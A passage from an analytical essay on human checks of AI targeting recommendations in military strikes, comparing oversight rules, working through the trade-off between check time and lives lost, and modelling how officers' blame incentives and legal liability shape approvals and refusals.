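|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | No | Those who plan or decide on the attack | No | No |
| Directive 3000.09 (weapons only) | No | Not for each target | Not for each check | Training |
| Political Declaration | No | Not for each target | Not for each check | Training |
| JSP 936 | No | A senior officer for each organisation | Not for each check | Training |
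| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | No | An accountable person for each engagement | Logs of the system's reasoning and output | Training |
| CSET | No | A responsible-AI officer for each unit | Incidents and harm | Exams and unit certification |
| Talbert | No | Separate people to find and authorise | A one-sentence reason | No |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for checking a recommendation. An officer could meet a ten-minute minimum without checking anything, simply by leaving the file open. But the minimum would still limit how many targets a commander could demand. One reviewer could approve at most 48 targets in an eight-hour shift, compared with 1,440 at 20 seconds each.

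CSET's exams come closest to testing the checkers, but an officer can know a system's limits and still miss its errors. A more direct test would add known errors to the recommendations in an exercise and count how many the staff catch. If they catch 16 out of 20, the estimate is 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 per cent. In the first worked example of a single check, checking stopped being worthwhile when the officer caught fewer than 59 per cent of errors, so 20 cases would just fail to rule out a rate below that threshold. If they catch 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent. The exercise should also count how many sound recommendations the staff reject.

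Talbert points out that software may show a commander one target and filter out the alternatives, a problem none of these tests would detect. He would require systems to show competing interpretations or alternative targets for some decisions, even if this takes longer. That is a useful guard against errors of omission, although the software would still determine which alternatives appear.

### When a fixed check costs lives

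The main objection to fixed requirements is that delay can kill people too. Suppose a mobile launcher has a 5 per cent chance of firing in any given minute, and its missile would kill ten people on average. Striking the wrong vehicle would kill 30 civilians. A ten-minute check that catches 80 per cent of errors gives the launcher about a 40 per cent chance to fire, which would kill four people on average. If all lives count equally, the check is worth making only when the identification has more than about a 17 per cent chance of being wrong.

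The delay from a one-minute check that catches half the errors loses an average of only half a life. The check is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds about 3 per cent. A rule requiring the full ten-minute check would therefore do harm in many cases where a one-minute check would help. For an old building that nobody expects to move or fire, delay does little harm, and the longer check is worthwhile at much lower error rates.

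Talbert accepts that some of his safeguards must be set aside in missile defence or against drone swarms, where seconds matter, and would reserve the slowest steps for deliberate and irreversible strikes. He also expects people under pressure to work around the rules or follow them without thinking. For example, requiring a one-sentence reason does little good if everyone pastes the same sentence.

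The revised US targeting doctrine suggests that the speed of future war and rivals' advances in AI may require completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV. That argument is plausible for defence against fast weapons, but it is a weak reason to shorten checks on fixed targets before an offensive, because the attacker controls the timetable.

Hegseth has applied similar reasoning to buying and fielding equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that his September memo on counter-drone systems told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and required a signed explanation for any rejected request. The memo does not cover decisions to fire. If a headquarters applied the same rule to targets, requiring explanations only for refusals, approving would become the easier choice.

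### Who takes the blame

Officers also consider what will happen to them if they are wrong. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that a commander who errs by following personal judgment may look negligent, while one who follows AI can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. An officer who overrides a correct recommendation is in an especially awkward position, because the record will show that the AI was right.

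A simple model shows how this could affect decisions. Let *q* be the officer's estimate of the chance that a recommended strike is wrong. Let *B* be the personal blame for approving a wrong strike and *R* the blame for refusing a sound one. An officer who wants only to minimize expected blame will refuse when *q·B* > (1 − *q*)·*R*, which means when *q* exceeds *R*/(*R* + *B*).

If *R* is three times *B*, the officer refuses only when at least 75 per cent sure that the strike is wrong. Suppose that, for the army and the people it might harm, a wrong strike is ten times as bad as missing a sound one. The officer should then refuse whenever the chance that the strike is wrong is above about 9 per cent. Between 9 and 75 per cent, even a well-calibrated officer would approve strikes that should be refused, and an observer could easily mistake this for automation bias.

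Under the opposite arrangement, if a wrong approval brings 99 times as much blame as a wrong refusal, the officer will refuse whenever doubt exceeds 1 per cent and will reject many sound strikes. This would look like algorithm aversion even if the officer's trust in the software matched its reliability.

Hay has little direct evidence that military careers work as he describes, and deferring to a machine does not always protect the person who defers. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director who had not stopped the missile. But outcomes are often lopsided in the way Hay fears. An officer who refuses a strike looks mistaken if the man on the list later attacks someone, but rarely gets credit if no attack follows, because nobody learns whether the identification was wrong.

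Teams may also check less together when they use automation. Hay describes NASA flight-deck experiments in which crews with automated checklists talked less before deciding, and followed wrong cues more often, than crews with paper checklists. An officer who doubts a recommendation is less likely to risk overriding it alone if no colleague has voiced the same doubts.

Criminal law could increase the personal risk of approving a recommendation without checking it. Bo explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Based on the early reports about Minab, she thought it would be difficult to argue that those responsible had neither intended an unlawful attack nor consciously accepted the risk of one. That is a strong conclusion about staff who may honestly have believed the building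 was a naval facility. It would be better supported if, as CNN's sources later claimed, senior commanders approved entries despite warnings that the intelligence was out of date.

When liability depends on knowing about a risk, checking a recommendation can leave an officer more exposed than not checking it. An officer who approves a strike after opening the file and seeing that the image is seven years old has left evidence of knowing the risk, while one who never opened the file has not. Article 57 partly corrects this, because failing to make a feasible check is a breach whether or not the officer knew what it would have revealed. A log of which files each reviewer opened would make that failure visible. Requiring a short reason for every approval as well as every refusal would mean that officers no longer face extra paperwork for acting on their doubts.
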